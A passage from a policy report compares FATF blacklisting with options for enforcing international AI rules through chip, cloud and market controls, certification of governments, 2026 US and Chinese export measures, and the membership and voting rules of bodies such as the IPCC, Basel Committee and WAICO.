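The best evidence that the FATF's lists change what governments do comes from the political scientist Julia Morse. *Blacklists, Market Enforcement, and the Global Regime to Combat Terrorist Financing* (2019) compares how soon listed and unlisted countries criminalized terrorist financing in the way the FATF requires. Listed countries acted sooner, and the pressure was greater on countries that depended more on international finance. Her book *The Bankers' Blacklist* (2022) adds interviews and case studies to show how the pressure reaches governments. The lists give banks a quick way to judge the risk of countries they know little about.

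The timing of Thailand's reform fits this account. The FATF first listed the country in 2010 and moved it to a more severe list in February 2012. Thailand passed a new law on terrorist financing within a year and left the lists in June 2013.

The FATF, however, lists countries that have weak laws, and it gives them expert advice and a plan setting out which laws to pass. Some of the effect may come from the plan and the advice instead of the markets. The best reason to think that markets matter too is the finding that financially exposed countries responded more.

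A simple comparison could also underestimate the effect, because governments often act to avoid a listing. The threat of listing led South Africa to pass two large reform laws quickly in December 2022, as its observation period was ending. The FATF listed it two months later anyway, and the government took until October 2025 to complete 22 further actions, many of them to show results in investigations, prosecutions and supervision.

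### How much listing costs

Capital inflows fell by an average of 7.6% of GDP after a country was grey-listed, according to *The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows* (Kida and Paetzold, 2021). Officials quote this estimate more often than any other. Kida and Paetzold, working at the IMF, studied 89 emerging and developing countries from 2000 to 2017 and used machine learning to choose which of many economic and political factors to control for. They estimated that direct investment, such as building a factory, fell by 3.0% of GDP, purchases of shares and bonds by 2.9%, and other flows, mainly bank loans, by 3.6%. These three figures do not add up to the total because they estimated each type separately.

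For a country with a GDP of $100 billion, the estimate implies a loss of $7.6 billion. That seems too high as a general rule, since many developing countries do not attract that much foreign capital in a normal year. Countries also tend to get into trouble with the FATF when they have other problems, such as a war or a banking crisis, and no statistical method can control for a problem missing from the data.

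Other studies found smaller effects:

- Collin, Cook and Soramäki (2016), in *The Impact of Anti-Money Laundering Regulation on Payment Flows*, used records from SWIFT, the network that banks use to send payment messages. Grey-listed countries received up to 10% fewer payments from abroad, but the number they sent did not change.
- Balakina, D'Andrea and Masciandaro (2017), in *Bank secrecy in offshore centres and capital flows*, examined 126 countries from 1996 to 2014 and found no general tendency for listing to drive foreign capital away.

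The studies measure different things, so they do not directly contradict each other. A country could receive fewer small payments while large investors carried on as before. An average may also hide big differences between countries. The United Arab Emirates was on the grey list from March 2022 to February 2024, and foreign direct investment there rose in both 2022 and 2023. Vietnam received a record amount, about $25 billion, in 2024, its first full year on the list. Manufacturers seeking an alternative to China evidently cared more about Vietnam's factories than about its money-laundering controls, which may help explain why the government has been slow to reform.

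The United Arab Emirates reformed even though investors kept coming. Its government wanted Dubai and Abu Dhabi to be seen as respectable financial centres, and being on the grey list undermined that. The evidence that listing leads governments to change their laws is therefore stronger than the evidence on how much it costs them. Governments may reform because they fear how markets will react, or because they are embarrassed, before any money leaves.

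### Good laws, little money recovered

The FATF's own review in 2022 found that 76% of the countries it examined had adequate laws and institutions, up from 36% in 2012. They scored much worse on results. For instance, about half had suitable laws on finding the real owners of companies, but only 9% were effective at it. If a list rewards countries for passing laws, they will pass them without necessarily making them work, which is why the FATF has moved its evaluations towards results.

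In *Anti-money laundering: The world's least effective policy experiment?*, Pol (2020) judged the whole system by how much money criminals lose. Pol estimated that authorities recover less than 0.1% of criminal proceeds, and that banks and other businesses spend more than a hundred times as much on compliance as governments recover.

Nobody knows how much money criminals make, so estimates of the share that authorities seize are very uncertain. The UN's drugs and crime office put it at around 0.2% in 2011, and Europol later estimated that EU countries confiscated about 1.1% of criminal profits. By either estimate, criminals keep nearly all the money.

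The system also has benefits beyond confiscation. Customer checks may deter some crimes, and bank records help the police find suspects even in cases where they recover no money. These benefits could be large, but the system's supporters have not shown that they are. *Financial Crime Fighting in the Digital Age* (2026), GCFFC's report on a meeting of about 170 officials, bankers and researchers, acknowledges that nobody measures the preventive effect.

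In 2023 the FATF strengthened its Recommendations on recovering assets. It now expects countries to be able to freeze suspicious transactions quickly and, in some cases, confiscate property without first convicting its owner. It will take most of the current round of evaluations to find out whether countries recover more as a result.

### Banks that drop their customers

Regulators call it de-risking when banks close the accounts of a whole group of customers instead of judging each one. In 2013 Barclays decided to close the accounts of many money-transfer companies, including the largest one serving Somalia, where many families lived on money from relatives abroad. A court order temporarily kept that company's account open.

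Banks have also cut many of their links with one another. Rice, von Peter and Boar (2020), in *On the global retreat of correspondent banks*, found that the number of correspondent banks, which provide cross-border services through these links, fell by about 20% between 2011 and 2018, although the value of payments rose. Countries with poor governance and weak controls on illicit money lost more of these banks. Low profits and mergers also contributed, so the FATF is responsible for only part of the decline.

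De-risking can defeat the purpose of the rules, because people who lose their bank accounts may carry cash or use informal dealers, which are much harder for the police to trace.

The FATF has responded mainly by changing its texts. It tells members that extra checks should not stop aid or money that migrants send home. It revised its first Recommendation in 2025 to encourage simpler checks for low-risk customers, and in June 2026 it added a humanitarian exemption to the Recommendation on terrorist sanctions. These changes help a bank that wants to keep a customer, but they do nothing about the unprofitable small account in the example. A regulator can tell a bank not to drop customers without good reason, but the bank will still expect a much larger penalty for keeping a bad customer than for dropping a good one.

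### Charities

The FATF used to describe charities as particularly vulnerable to abuse by terrorists, so governments hostile to their critics could present restrictions on charities as compliance with an international standard.

In December 2020, Türkiye passed a law with the stated aim of stopping the financing of weapons of mass destruction, an area where an FATF evaluation had found gaps. The law also let the interior minister suspend charity officials facing terrorism charges. This power was considerable because Türkiye has brought such charges against many journalists and activists. In 2020, Serbia's anti-money-laundering agency asked banks for the records of 37 organisations and 20 individuals, including investigative journalists and human rights groups.

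In 2016, the FATF dropped its claim that charities are particularly vulnerable to terrorist abuse. When it grey-listed Türkiye in 2021, it urged the government not to disrupt legitimate charities. In 2023, it told governments to limit their measures to charities at real risk of such abuse and to keep those measures proportionate.

This was a sensible correction, but it came late. The original Recommendation on charities dates from 2001, and many governments had written strict laws before the FATF revised it. The revised standard allows assessors to lower a government's rating for going too far, and unless they do so, a government gains nothing with the FATF by repealing such a law. But the governments they mark down will be able to cite years of FATF advice in their defence.

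### Powerful countries

No G7 country has ever been on either list. In its 2016 evaluation, the United States received the worst rating on four Recommendations, including the one on finding out who owns companies. Foreign criminals could use anonymous American companies to hide money in the world's largest financial market. But the country's other ratings were good, so it did not meet the criteria for a review.

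The FATF's review criteria count a country's bad ratings but do not measure how much criminal money passes through each weakness. A weakness in Delaware's company register counts the same as one in Haiti's. The 2024 reforms affect which countries the FATF reviews first, but a large financial centre with a single serious weakness can still avoid review. Tom Keatinge of the Royal United Services Institute, a British think tank, called for higher standards for such centres in the institute's *FATF Unveils New ‘Gray List’ Criteria, Easing Pressure on Poorer Countries* (2024).

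Congress passed a law in 2021 that required companies to tell the Treasury who owned them, and the FATF raised the American rating in 2024. A year later, the Treasury exempted American companies from the requirement. FATF assessors visited again in March 2026 (FATF, 2026). Any leniency toward the United States would probably show in their verdict on company ownership.

Pressure on rich members can work without a listing. In June 2014 the FATF publicly criticised Japan for failing to correct weaknesses that assessors had found in 2008, and the Japanese parliament passed the main laws needed to fix them that November. The FATF has also grey-listed some of its own members, including Iceland in 2019, Türkiye in 2021 and South Africa in 2023. It has been stricter with smaller economies than with large ones, but membership alone does not protect a country from being listed.

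Politics can also prolong a listing. Pakistan joined the grey list in June 2018. In June 2021, the FATF found that Pakistan had largely completed 26 of the 27 actions in its plan, but kept it on the list and added a second plan. The next month, India's foreign minister told members of his party that Pakistan had stayed on the list because of India's efforts. The remaining action, prosecuting leaders of terrorist groups, was important enough that the FATF might have kept Pakistan on the list anyway. But the minister's remark made it easy for Pakistan's government to dismiss the process as a rival's campaign. Pakistan completed both plans and left the list in October 2022.

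Russia is the hardest case. The FATF suspended the country's membership on 24 February 2023, a year after the full-scale invasion of Ukraine, because the war went against the organisation's principles. Russia can no longer attend meetings or take part in decisions, but it still has to apply the Recommendations and remains in the regional body for Eurasia. Ukraine has repeatedly asked the FATF to put Russia on the black list. The FATF has not done so, and it would struggle to reach a consensus with China, India and Saudi Arabia among its members.

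The EU therefore acted alone. In December 2025 the European Commission put Russia on its own list, in a new category for countries that are on neither FATF list but have lost their rights in the organisation, as FIAU's *EU Commission Delegated Acts on High-Risk Third Countries* explains. The Commission's stated reasons concerned money laundering, not the war. They included Russia's weak rules on company ownership and crypto-assets, and doubts about the independence of its financial intelligence unit.

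The Commission had tried to go beyond the FATF's lists once before, in 2019, when it proposed a list that included Saudi Arabia and four US territories. The EU's member governments rejected it unanimously after the Saudi and US governments objected. By 2025 the member governments had been sanctioning Russia for years and had little business left to lose there.

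## What could enforce AI rules: chips, cloud computing and market access

Banks act on the FATF's lists because they fear heavy fines for handling criminal money. An AI body would struggle to find companies in the same position. A chip maker that turns away a customer in a badly supervised country loses a sale and avoids no penalty, so it will usually refuse only if its own government forbids the sale. Governments would therefore have to do most of the enforcing, by controlling things that other countries need.

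### Four sources of pressure

| Source | Who controls it | How concentrated it is | How a state could get round it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced chips and the machines that make them | The United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, South Korea and Japan | Extremely, at several steps | Smuggling, stockpiles, home-made chips, renting abroad |
| Rented computing | Mainly American cloud companies | Highly, but with many smaller providers | Front companies, providers in other countries |
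| Large consumer markets | Governments, above all the EU, the United States and China | Moderately | Selling elsewhere, using models only at home |
| Insurance and investment | Insurers, funds and big technology companies | Little for insurance, more for investment | State guarantees and state money |

Chips are the tightest bottleneck. The American company Nvidia designs most of the chips that developers train models on, and TSMC in Taiwan manufactures them. ASML in the Netherlands is the only company that sells the machines for printing the finest circuits. But a country that loses access keeps the chips it already has, so a cutoff would put pressure on it only gradually.

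Chip sales can also carry conditions. In January 2026 the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) began reviewing sales of Nvidia's H200 chip to China case by case instead of presuming refusal, according to its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). The total computing power of the exports may not exceed half of what the seller ships to American customers, according to ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau*. An outside laboratory must check every shipment, and the buyer must screen remote users, according to the Federal Register text. None of these conditions concerns how the buyer's government supervises AI developers, but an exporting government could add such a condition to the same license application.

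Unlike a chip seller, a cloud company can cut off a customer immediately and see how much computing the customer uses. Amazon, Microsoft and Google have more than half of the world cloud market, which gives the US government most of the control. Smaller providers are harder to watch, especially if a customer rents through a front company.

Governments directly control access to their own markets, and in aviation they use that control to enforce safety rules. The United States can bar a country's airlines if that country's regulator falls short of international standards. Enforcing AI rules this way would be much harder because, while it is easy to see which country an airliner comes from, it is hard to tell whether an engineer wrote an imported car's software using a model trained in a country with lax rules.

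Insurance works well as an enforcement tool in shipping, where a dozen mutual insurers cover about 90% of the world's ocean-going tonnage and ports turn away ships without cover. But Russia assembled a "shadow fleet" with obscure insurers to carry its oil after Western governments restricted cover. AI developers generally do not need insurance to release a model, and insurers have little claims history to use in setting prices. Insurance could reward careful companies, but it is unlikely to change a government's behavior.

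Investment gives governments more control, though mostly over companies at home. Manus, which built an AI agent in China, moved its headquarters to Singapore in 2025, and Meta then agreed to buy it for $2 billion to $2.5 billion. Chinese authorities opened an investigation within two weeks and prohibited the purchase in April 2026 (Rong Zhihui, 2026, in the Chinese magazine *Nanfengchuang*). Manus ended the deal in August. China was able to block the sale even though Manus was based in Singapore, but blocking a sale does not make AI safer. Restricting investment also does not stop a government from funding a reckless developer itself.

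### Certifying governments instead of companies

The fullest plan for using such pressure comes from Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023), in *International Governance of Civilian AI*. They propose an International AI Organization that would certify jurisdictions, meaning countries or other territories with their own laws, for how well they oversee AI. Their approach, jurisdictional certification, has six steps:

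1. Countries with leading AI industries set up regulators, help others to do the same and agree on minimum standards.
2. A group of them founds the organisation, which turns the standards into requirements for national law. For instance, a government might have to license models trained with more than 10²⁴ operations, the companies that train them, and data centres with more than 1,000 advanced chips.
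3. The organisation checks whether each country has the laws and can enforce them, and certifies those that pass.
4. Members ban imports of products that rely on AI from uncertified countries.
5. Members can also refuse to export chips and other inputs for AI to those countries.
6. In a stricter version, a country must adopt these trade restrictions to be certified itself.

The last step deals with a common weakness of sanctions, which is that they usually also hurt the country imposing them, so each government would rather leave them to others. Under the stricter version, a member that kept trading with an uncertified country would risk losing its own certificate. Trager and colleagues concede that this version would be harder to launch, and that if a large market left, others could follow.

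The proposal is to certify countries rather than companies, largely to protect secrets. For example, an American regulator would inspect American developers, and foreign reviewers would inspect only the regulator. A small country without enough engineers could ask the international organisation to inspect its companies.

This protection is incomplete because writing the standards may also require secret knowledge. Suppose a developer finds a way to train equally capable models with a tenth of the computing power. The organisation should then lower its threshold from 10²⁴ to 10²³ operations, but the developer and its government would have good reason not to reveal the discovery. Trager and colleagues suggest that the organisation could sometimes consider a standard that a country recommends without explaining the technical reasons. That might work among allies, but China is unlikely to accept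 a limit that the United States recommends without explanation.

Trade law is a smaller obstacle. World Trade Organization agreements allow restrictions that protect safety or national security, provided governments do not use them to discriminate arbitrarily or shelter their own companies. A government could defend a ban more easily if an international body had drawn up the banned list using published criteria than if the government had drawn it up itself.

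The evidence that the plan would work comes mainly from other industries. Trager and colleagues point out that civil aviation had 41 accidents in 1944, when governments founded its international organisation, and 23 in 2019, despite an enormous rise in passengers. Better aircraft and navigation must explain much of the drop. They also cite rising compliance with the FATF's Recommendations, but that measures countries' laws more than their results. These precedents show that governments can run such a system, but they are weaker evidence of how much safer it would make AI.

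Trager and colleagues wanted governments to agree on the structure within six months of a summit, but more than three years later, no such organisation exists.

### How much of the supply the members need

An invented example shows when exclusion from chip supplies would change a government's decision. Suppose lax AI rules earn a state $2 billion a year by attracting developers, and full access to advanced chips is worth $5 billion a year to it. If the suppliers that enforce the rules control 80% of the chips, exclusion costs the state $4 billion a year, so it does better to comply. If they control only 30%, exclusion costs $1.5 billion, and the state keeps its lax rules. The state breaks even when the suppliers control 40%, because exclusion then costs the same $2 billion that lax rules earn.

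The arrangement can therefore fail if one large supplier leaves. If the members together provide 80% of supply and one country accounts for 50 of those percentage points, the others supply only 30% once it leaves, and states that had complied with the rules no longer have a reason to comply.

Pressure also weakens as other suppliers expand. If they fill a quarter of the remaining shortfall each year, the cost of exclusion falls from $4 billion in the first year to $3 billion, $2.25 billion and then about $1.7 billion. A state that can endure three years of such losses will do better by holding out. Export controls may speed up the expansion, because they guarantee customers for rival suppliers.

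Finally, the gain from lax rules may be much larger for a country with leading developers. If it were $10 billion a year, even complete exclusion would not be enough.

### What Washington and Beijing did in 2026

Governments have already used these tools without an international body. The most abrupt case came on 12 June, when the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to obtain a licence before letting any foreign person use its new Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. SiliconANGLE's *White House forces Anthropic to disable new frontier models* (2026) reported that the order covered citizens of allied countries and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic disabled both models for everyone because it could not check users' nationality in real time, according to Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman of Reuters.

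Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) reports that officials imposed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable models after hearing that researchers had found a way past their safeguards. On 26 June the department let certain trusted partners use Mythos 5. It lifted the controls on both models four days later, after Anthropic had added safeguards, according to the Washington Examiner's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's advanced Mythos and Fable models*.

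No international list could have worked so quickly. The developer was subject to the government's laws, so the government did not need to persuade any bank or foreign supplier. But its procedure would be a poor model for an international body. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* noted that the government did not publish the order, and the head of BIS told Congress that other agencies had not reviewed it and did not have to, according to S&P Global (2026). The legal basis was also new, because BIS had advised companies since 2009 that using software remotely was not an export. An Anthropic customer with staff in Canada sued to overturn the order.

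The second American case concerns rented computing. Chinese companies already needed a licence to receive advanced chips at their subsidiaries anywhere in the world, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits*, but they could still use chips in someone else's data centre. BIS (2026) presented its November 2026 rule as a way to stop such arrangements in third countries from defeating existing controls.

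The rule requires an exporter to get a licence if it knows that its chips will go to a data centre that provides "significant" computing to companies with headquarters in China or certain other countries. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold for "significant", which works out at about 760 H200 chips. Running at 40% of their rated speed, that many chips would need about 13 months to perform 10²⁵ operations, the EU AI Act's threshold. Linked data centres count together, so an operator cannot avoid the rule by splitting one customer's work among them. Operators that already provide this much computing have 90 days to get a licence.

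The rule also applies to American chips inside foreign-made equipment, so a supplier's government can influence what a data centre in Malaysia does for a customer in China. Jurisdictional certification would need this kind of reach. That government has much less influence over a data centre that contains no American technology.

On 16 October, China proposed its own controls on 23 AI technologies, including some for models, agents and computing clusters. According to Rong, a model's core technology would be restricted if the model took at least 10²⁶ operations to train, had at least 2 trillion parameters or ranked among the world's ten most capable. China's Ministry of Commerce (2026) took comments until 15 November, and exporters must register transfers of the listed technologies until the final rules take effect.

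Washington's June order treated a foreigner's use of a model over the internet as an export. The Chinese draft would leave such use unrestricted, including through apps and websites, and control the transfer of the technology itself, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). In its November rule, the United States also removed the export category it had created in 2025 for model weights. Governments would have to agree on what counts as trade before they could agree to restrict trade with uncertified countries.

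### Using a rival's tools for a common rule

The existing controls would help an international body because governments have already written licence forms, trained officials and made companies check their customers. But governments mostly use these tools to stay ahead of each other. Li (2026), in *US-China AI rivalry, part 2*, describes competition spreading from the models to the rules that govern them.

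Both governments have also tied access to their technology to political alignment. Under an American rule of January 2025, destinations that accepted certain safety and security measures could get advanced models and chips, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*. This resembled certification, but the countries with the easiest access were allies and partners such as Japan, Germany and Taiwan, according to a summary on JD Supra. The next administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, and formally rescinded most of it in November 2026. China promises easier technology exports among members of the World AI Cooperation Organization, which it promotes, according to Xie and Huang's *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》* (2026).

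A penalty changes a state's behaviour only if the state expects compliance to end it. In the example with 80% of supply, complying is worth $4 billion if it brings full access. If the state sees only a 40% chance of getting that access, the expected value falls to $1.6 billion, less than the $2 billion it would give up by complying. US policy on chip sales to China has changed direction several times in two years, so a government might reasonably doubt that good AI supervision would secure its supply.

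Trager and colleagues add to this doubt because they expect certification to be necessary but not sufficient for receiving sensitive exports. A country could reform its laws, earn the certificate and still be refused chips for unrelated reasons. Members could reduce this risk by promising to license exports to certified countries unless the exporting government publishes a specific security objection. The organisation could then count the objections and show which members kept their promise. The United States and China are very unlikely to make that promise to each other, but they might make it to Kenya or Brazil.

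### Countries that need little from others

Lists work best on countries that depend on outsiders. The United States and China, where companies build most frontier models, depend on outsiders less than most countries do.

The United States depends on Taiwan for chip manufacturing, the Netherlands for chipmaking machines and South Korea for memory chips. Those three could in principle refuse to supply a country whose AI rules fell short, but it is very hard to imagine them cutting off American developers to enforce a certificate. Taiwan and South Korea rely on American military protection, the Netherlands is in NATO, and ASML's machines contain American parts that give the US government a say in where they go.

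China has faced American chip controls since October 2022. A bad verdict from an AI body would add little to them, much as the FATF's black list adds little to the sanctions on Iran. Chinese companies have also had four years to find other suppliers and develop domestic ones. China can retaliate too, since it refines most of the world's rare earths, which manufacturers of electronics and advanced machinery need.

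The two countries would therefore have to enforce any limit on each other, each complying as long as it could see the other complying. They made a small start in September 2026, when they set up a dialogue and a channel for reporting incidents involving advanced AI, according to AsiaOne.

Certification could still be useful if the two powers agreed on rules. A developer that disliked the common rules might move to a third country, as Manus did for other reasons, and that country might welcome the investment. But the country would almost certainly need foreign chips, so the two powers and their suppliers could make it adopt the same rules. Without an agreement, an organisation would mostly discipline countries that pose much less danger than the two powers do.

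### What outside reviewers could check

Certification requires reviewers to judge a government's oversight without seeing everything that its developers do. Some of the evidence is easy to get:

| Subject | What reviewers could do | What they might miss |
|---|---|---|
| Laws | Read the statutes and question officials | Secret orders and exemptions |
| The regulator's skill | Give it a model with a known dangerous ability and see whether it finds it | Political pressure in a real case |
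| Large data centres | Compare reports with chip purchases, electricity use and satellite images | Smuggled chips and small, scattered sites |
| Training runs | Compare a sample of records with the computing used | Runs at sites that nobody has declared |

The test of the regulator's skill would be particularly valuable because a government can copy a licensing law in a few months but cannot fake a team that knows how to examine a model. Cihon, Kleinaltenkamp and Schuett (2021) warn in *AI Certification* that certification commonly fails in two ways: the certificate does not reflect what people do in practice, or the programme does not achieve its goal. Reviewers should therefore ask whether the regulator has ever delayed a release or made a developer change a model. If it has not, they should find out why before certifying the country.

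Counting chips is feasible because training a frontier model takes thousands of them in buildings that are hard to hide. Trager and colleagues suggest a register of chip owners in which each chip has a unique number. They also suggest giving regulators the technical means to confirm that a developer ran a declared project on the declared hardware, though a developer could still leave a run undeclared.

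Military work would be the largest gap. Trager and colleagues leave it out because they expect arms control to take longer. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) found that exemptions for defence and national security recur across the countries it studied. The rules for these fields are often unpublished, so reviewers could not tell whether a rule was secret or did not exist. A developer could move a dangerous training run into a defence contract, and its government could still keep the certificate.

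### Models that anyone can download

Trade restrictions have little effect on a model once its developer has published the weights. Anyone can copy them, and no supplier can withdraw them. A country that lost its certificate would keep every model it had already downloaded.

A country would still need chips to run a model with published weights, but not many. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a Chinese model of this kind, has 1.6 trillion parameters, which would fit in the memory of a dozen H200 chips if stored at one byte each. That is far fewer than the 1,000 chips in the data centres that Trager and colleagues would license, and it is also below the American threshold for remote use. Cutting off a country's chip supply could stop it from offering such a model to millions of users, but could not stop a small group from using the model for an attack.

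China's draft controls would exempt models whose weights are already public. Rong notes that these include DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which ranks in the world's top ten, and the open versions of Kimi K3 and Qwen3.8-Max, which have more than 2 trillion parameters. The controls would cover ERNIE 5.0, a closed model of similar size. For unreleased models, the commerce ministry promises nearly automatic licences to developers that want to publish, according to Xie and Huang. A state-affiliated account said on 22 October that DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed the registration to release models openly, according to *China won’t stop its AI from going global* (2026).

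This policy makes commercial sense for China and gives poorer countries access to capable models, but it would weaken a certification scheme. A standard for open models has to take effect before publication, when the developer's home government can still require tests and stop the release. An organisation could refuse to certify China if its government let developers publish dangerous models untested, but the refusal would do China little harm, and the models would remain available in every certified country.

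## Choosing members, decision rules and funding

An AI body that judged the United States and China without having them as members would have little influence over either. Its designers would therefore want both to join, but every member can block decisions and may later stop funding it. The IPCC, the Basel Committee and the FATF have faced these risks for decades under quite different arrangements.

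### The three models side by side

| | IPCC | Basel Committee | FATF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members | 195 governments | 45 central banks and supervisors from 28 jurisdictions | 38 countries and territories, plus two regional organisations |
| Who attends | Government delegates, with authors present to defend the science | Senior officials of the member agencies | Officials, often from finance ministries |
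| Decision rule | Consensus | Consensus | Consensus |
| Staff | Little more than a dozen, plus technical units and hundreds of unpaid authors | Small secretariat, mostly on loan from members | Secretariat at the OECD, with assessors on loan from governments |
| Money | Voluntary gifts, roughly $6 million a year | The Bank for International Settlements pays | Members pay fixed shares, on the OECD's scale |
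| Output | Reviews of research, without advice | Minimum standards, and grades for members' rules | Standards, evaluations and public lists |
| Outsiders | Almost no government is outside | They may comment, and many adopt the rules anyway | Regional bodies evaluate them, and the FATF can list them without giving them a vote |

Each body's goal directly determines its output and, for the most part, who attends its meetings. The goal also explains why nearly every government belongs to the IPCC, since its reports have to be hard for any government to disown. It explains less about which countries belong to the Basel Committee and the FATF. The Basel Committee began with the Group of Ten because those countries' central bank governors already met in Basel, and it admitted China, India and Brazil only after a crisis that started in the older members' own banks. The FATF needs the big financial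 centres as members for its lists to hurt the countries named on them, but that does not explain why only one African country is a member.

All three bodies decide by consensus although their goals differ, so the goal can't be the main reason. Governments dislike being outvoted. Consensus suits the IPCC, because a report that thirty governments had voted against would settle very little, but it hinders the FATF, because a country's allies can block its listing.

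All three secretariats are small, and people employed by other organisations do most of the work. Each body's goal determines who those people are and roughly how much money it needs, but the source of the money mostly depends on where the body happened to start. Power best explains the last row of the table. Haiti, for example, has no vote on its own grey-listing by the FATF but cannot ignore it.

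### What each extra member costs

Suppose each member has a 98% chance of accepting a draft, independently of the others. Under consensus every member has to accept, so with n members the draft passes with probability 0.98ⁿ. The last column shows how this probability changes if a draft can pass despite one or two objections.

| Members | Everyone must accept | Up to two may object |
|---|---|---|
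| 28 | 57% | 98% |
| 40 | 45% | 95% |
| 195 | 2% | 25% |

For 195 governments to have the same 57% chance of agreeing as 28, each would need a 99.7% chance of accepting. The chance of agreement also falls when a body has to decide often. If a body of 28 had to update its tests four times a year, it would get all four updates through only about 10% of the time.

The calculation is obviously wrong about the IPCC, whose governments have approved the summaries of all six completed assessments. It leaves out bargaining, in which delegates rewrite a sentence until the objector gives way, and pressure from allies and donors on a country that is holding out alone. It also doesn't account for the many delegations that dislike a text but stay silent because they don't want to be blamed for blocking it or have nobody to spare for the argument. Governments also object in groups. If all 195 followed the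 lead of ten blocs, the chance of success would be 82%.

Bargaining helps only if members can soften the text, though. Delegates can remove a line about fossil fuels, but they cannot make a publication date vague, which is part of the reason IPCC governments have failed six times to agree on a timetable. A capability threshold is more like the date, because if members make it vague to reach agreement, their regulators will apply it differently.

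An AI body could therefore require consensus for the basic duties but let updates to the tests pass even if two members object. This would be difficult if the two were the United States and China, but civil aviation offers a workable solution. The council of the International Civil Aviation Organization adopts standards by a two-thirds vote, and a state that cannot follow one notifies the others of the difference. A government that disliked a new AI test could likewise keep the old one, provided it said so publicly. Testing would be somewhat less uniform, but nobody could have forced that government to apply a non-binding rule it had rejected.

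Any three members, or the head of the secretariat, could be allowed to call an emergency meeting, because attending doesn't oblige anyone to agree to anything.

### Who might belong to an AI body

*The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (2024) compares three groups of countries that might write standards for frontier AI. The first is the original signatories of the Seoul Declaration, ten rich countries and the EU. The second either adds China to that group or is just the United States and China. The third is the joint AI committee of ISO and IEC, which then had 39 participating and 26 observing members.

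| Group | Speed of response | Legitimacy | Expertise | Example of a suitable standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seoul signatories | High | Low | High | Safety thresholds for frontier models |
| United States and China, with or without the others | Medium | Medium | High | Plans for responding to incidents |
| Global membership | Low | High | Low | Shared methods for interpretability (working out what happens inside a model) |

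These scores are judgements rather than measurements, but they are mostly plausible. The global committee scores low on expertise because its members are general standards bodies, which have to consult industry at home and may end up repeating what they hear. The paper's remedy is for AI safety institutes to become these bodies' main advisers.

The first row is harder to accept. Like-minded countries could certainly agree on a safety threshold sooner than a group that included China, but each state gains by breaking a threshold that delays a release, so the absence of a major rival matters more here than for almost any other standard. Ideally, according to the paper, other countries would copy what the institutes agreed. That is likely for a test method, which saves everyone work, and much less likely for a limit that puts the country adopting it at a disadvantage. The paper suggests that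 the groups could complement each other, with a small group drafting a standard and later submitting it to ISO and IEC.

Adan, Guest and Araujo (2024), in *Key questions for the International Network of AI Safety Institutes*, proposed to admit more countries without giving all of them the same rights:

- **Core members** would be countries with an established AI safety institute or something equivalent. They would vote, lead working groups and see everything the network shares, so they would also need strong cybersecurity.
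- **Associate members** would be countries whose governments had only begun to work on AI safety. They would join working groups and watch decisions without voting.
- **Observers** could be other countries, international organisations, universities or companies, and would contribute to particular projects.

Tiers based on skill are easy to defend, because a government can move up by hiring engineers. Adan and colleagues make an exception for China. They suggest admitting it as an associate, or inviting only certain Chinese institutions, such as the Shanghai AI Lab, as observers. Regardless of China's skill, they argue, core members might not want to work closely with Beijing. But China has one of the world's two leading AI industries, and it would probably stay away from a body where it could only watch others decide how to test its companies' models.

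Neither proposal has come about as written. The current evaluation network has nearly the same members as the Seoul group, but it sets no thresholds. Britain coordinates it alone, whereas Adan and colleagues expected Britain and the United States to hold permanent places in a secretariat, and China is still not a member. The pairing of the United States and China has arguably gone furthest. In September 2026 the two countries set up a channel for reporting AI incidents, which is close to the kind of cooperation the 2024 paper described as suitable for them, though they arranged it between themselves.

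### What Washington and Beijing will join

In February 2026 Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said "We totally reject global governance of AI", according to EconoTimes' *UK Plans to Center AI in 2027 G20 Presidency* (2026). Yet the administration takes part in the evaluation network, led the G20's compact on AI in September and talks to Beijing about incidents. None of these activities gives an outside official any authority over an American company. The United States might well join a club of regulators that decides by consensus if one of its own agencies held the seat, but it is very unlikely to join a UN agency with inspectors.

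China says it wants the UN at the centre, but it has also set up its own organisation. Premier Li Qiang proposed the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in July 2025, and 29 countries signed its founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. WAICO operates outside the UN system (Caixin Global, 2026), though Guterres attended the signing. By 9 November, it had 38 founding members, according to China's foreign ministry (Yicai, 2026).

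The agreement enters into force after three ratifications. China's legislature voted to ratify it on 6 November (Xinhua, *China passes law against cross-border corruption*, 2026) and Russia's government accepted it on 18 November (Vesti.ru, 2026), so ratification by one more founder is enough.

Magliveras (2026), a professor of international law, sees a problem with that low number. WAICO's council needs two-thirds of the members for a quorum. It decides by consensus or, if that fails, by a two-thirds vote of members present and voting. In an organisation of three, two members make a quorum, so China and Russia could take the first decisions alone. The rule looks more normal with all 38 members, when 26 make a quorum and 18 votes can carry a decision, though that is still fewer than half the members. Voting lets WAICO avoid the deadlocks of a body that decides only by consensus, but others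 may make decisions for a country that does not attend.

WAICO deals only with civilian AI, and its founders have not designed it to restrain anyone. Its priorities are training, access to technology and matching countries that need AI with those that supply it. The state broadcaster CCTV (2026) says joining will bring no "unnecessary" limits on a member's AI development. But WAICO's functions also include aligning governance rules and technical standards, so it could become a rival standard-setter. SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* (2026) leaves open whether members will shape those standards or just adopt Chinese ones. SESEC is a European project that follows standardisation in China, and European standards bodies would lose influence if members just adopted Chinese standards.

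### A voice for developing countries

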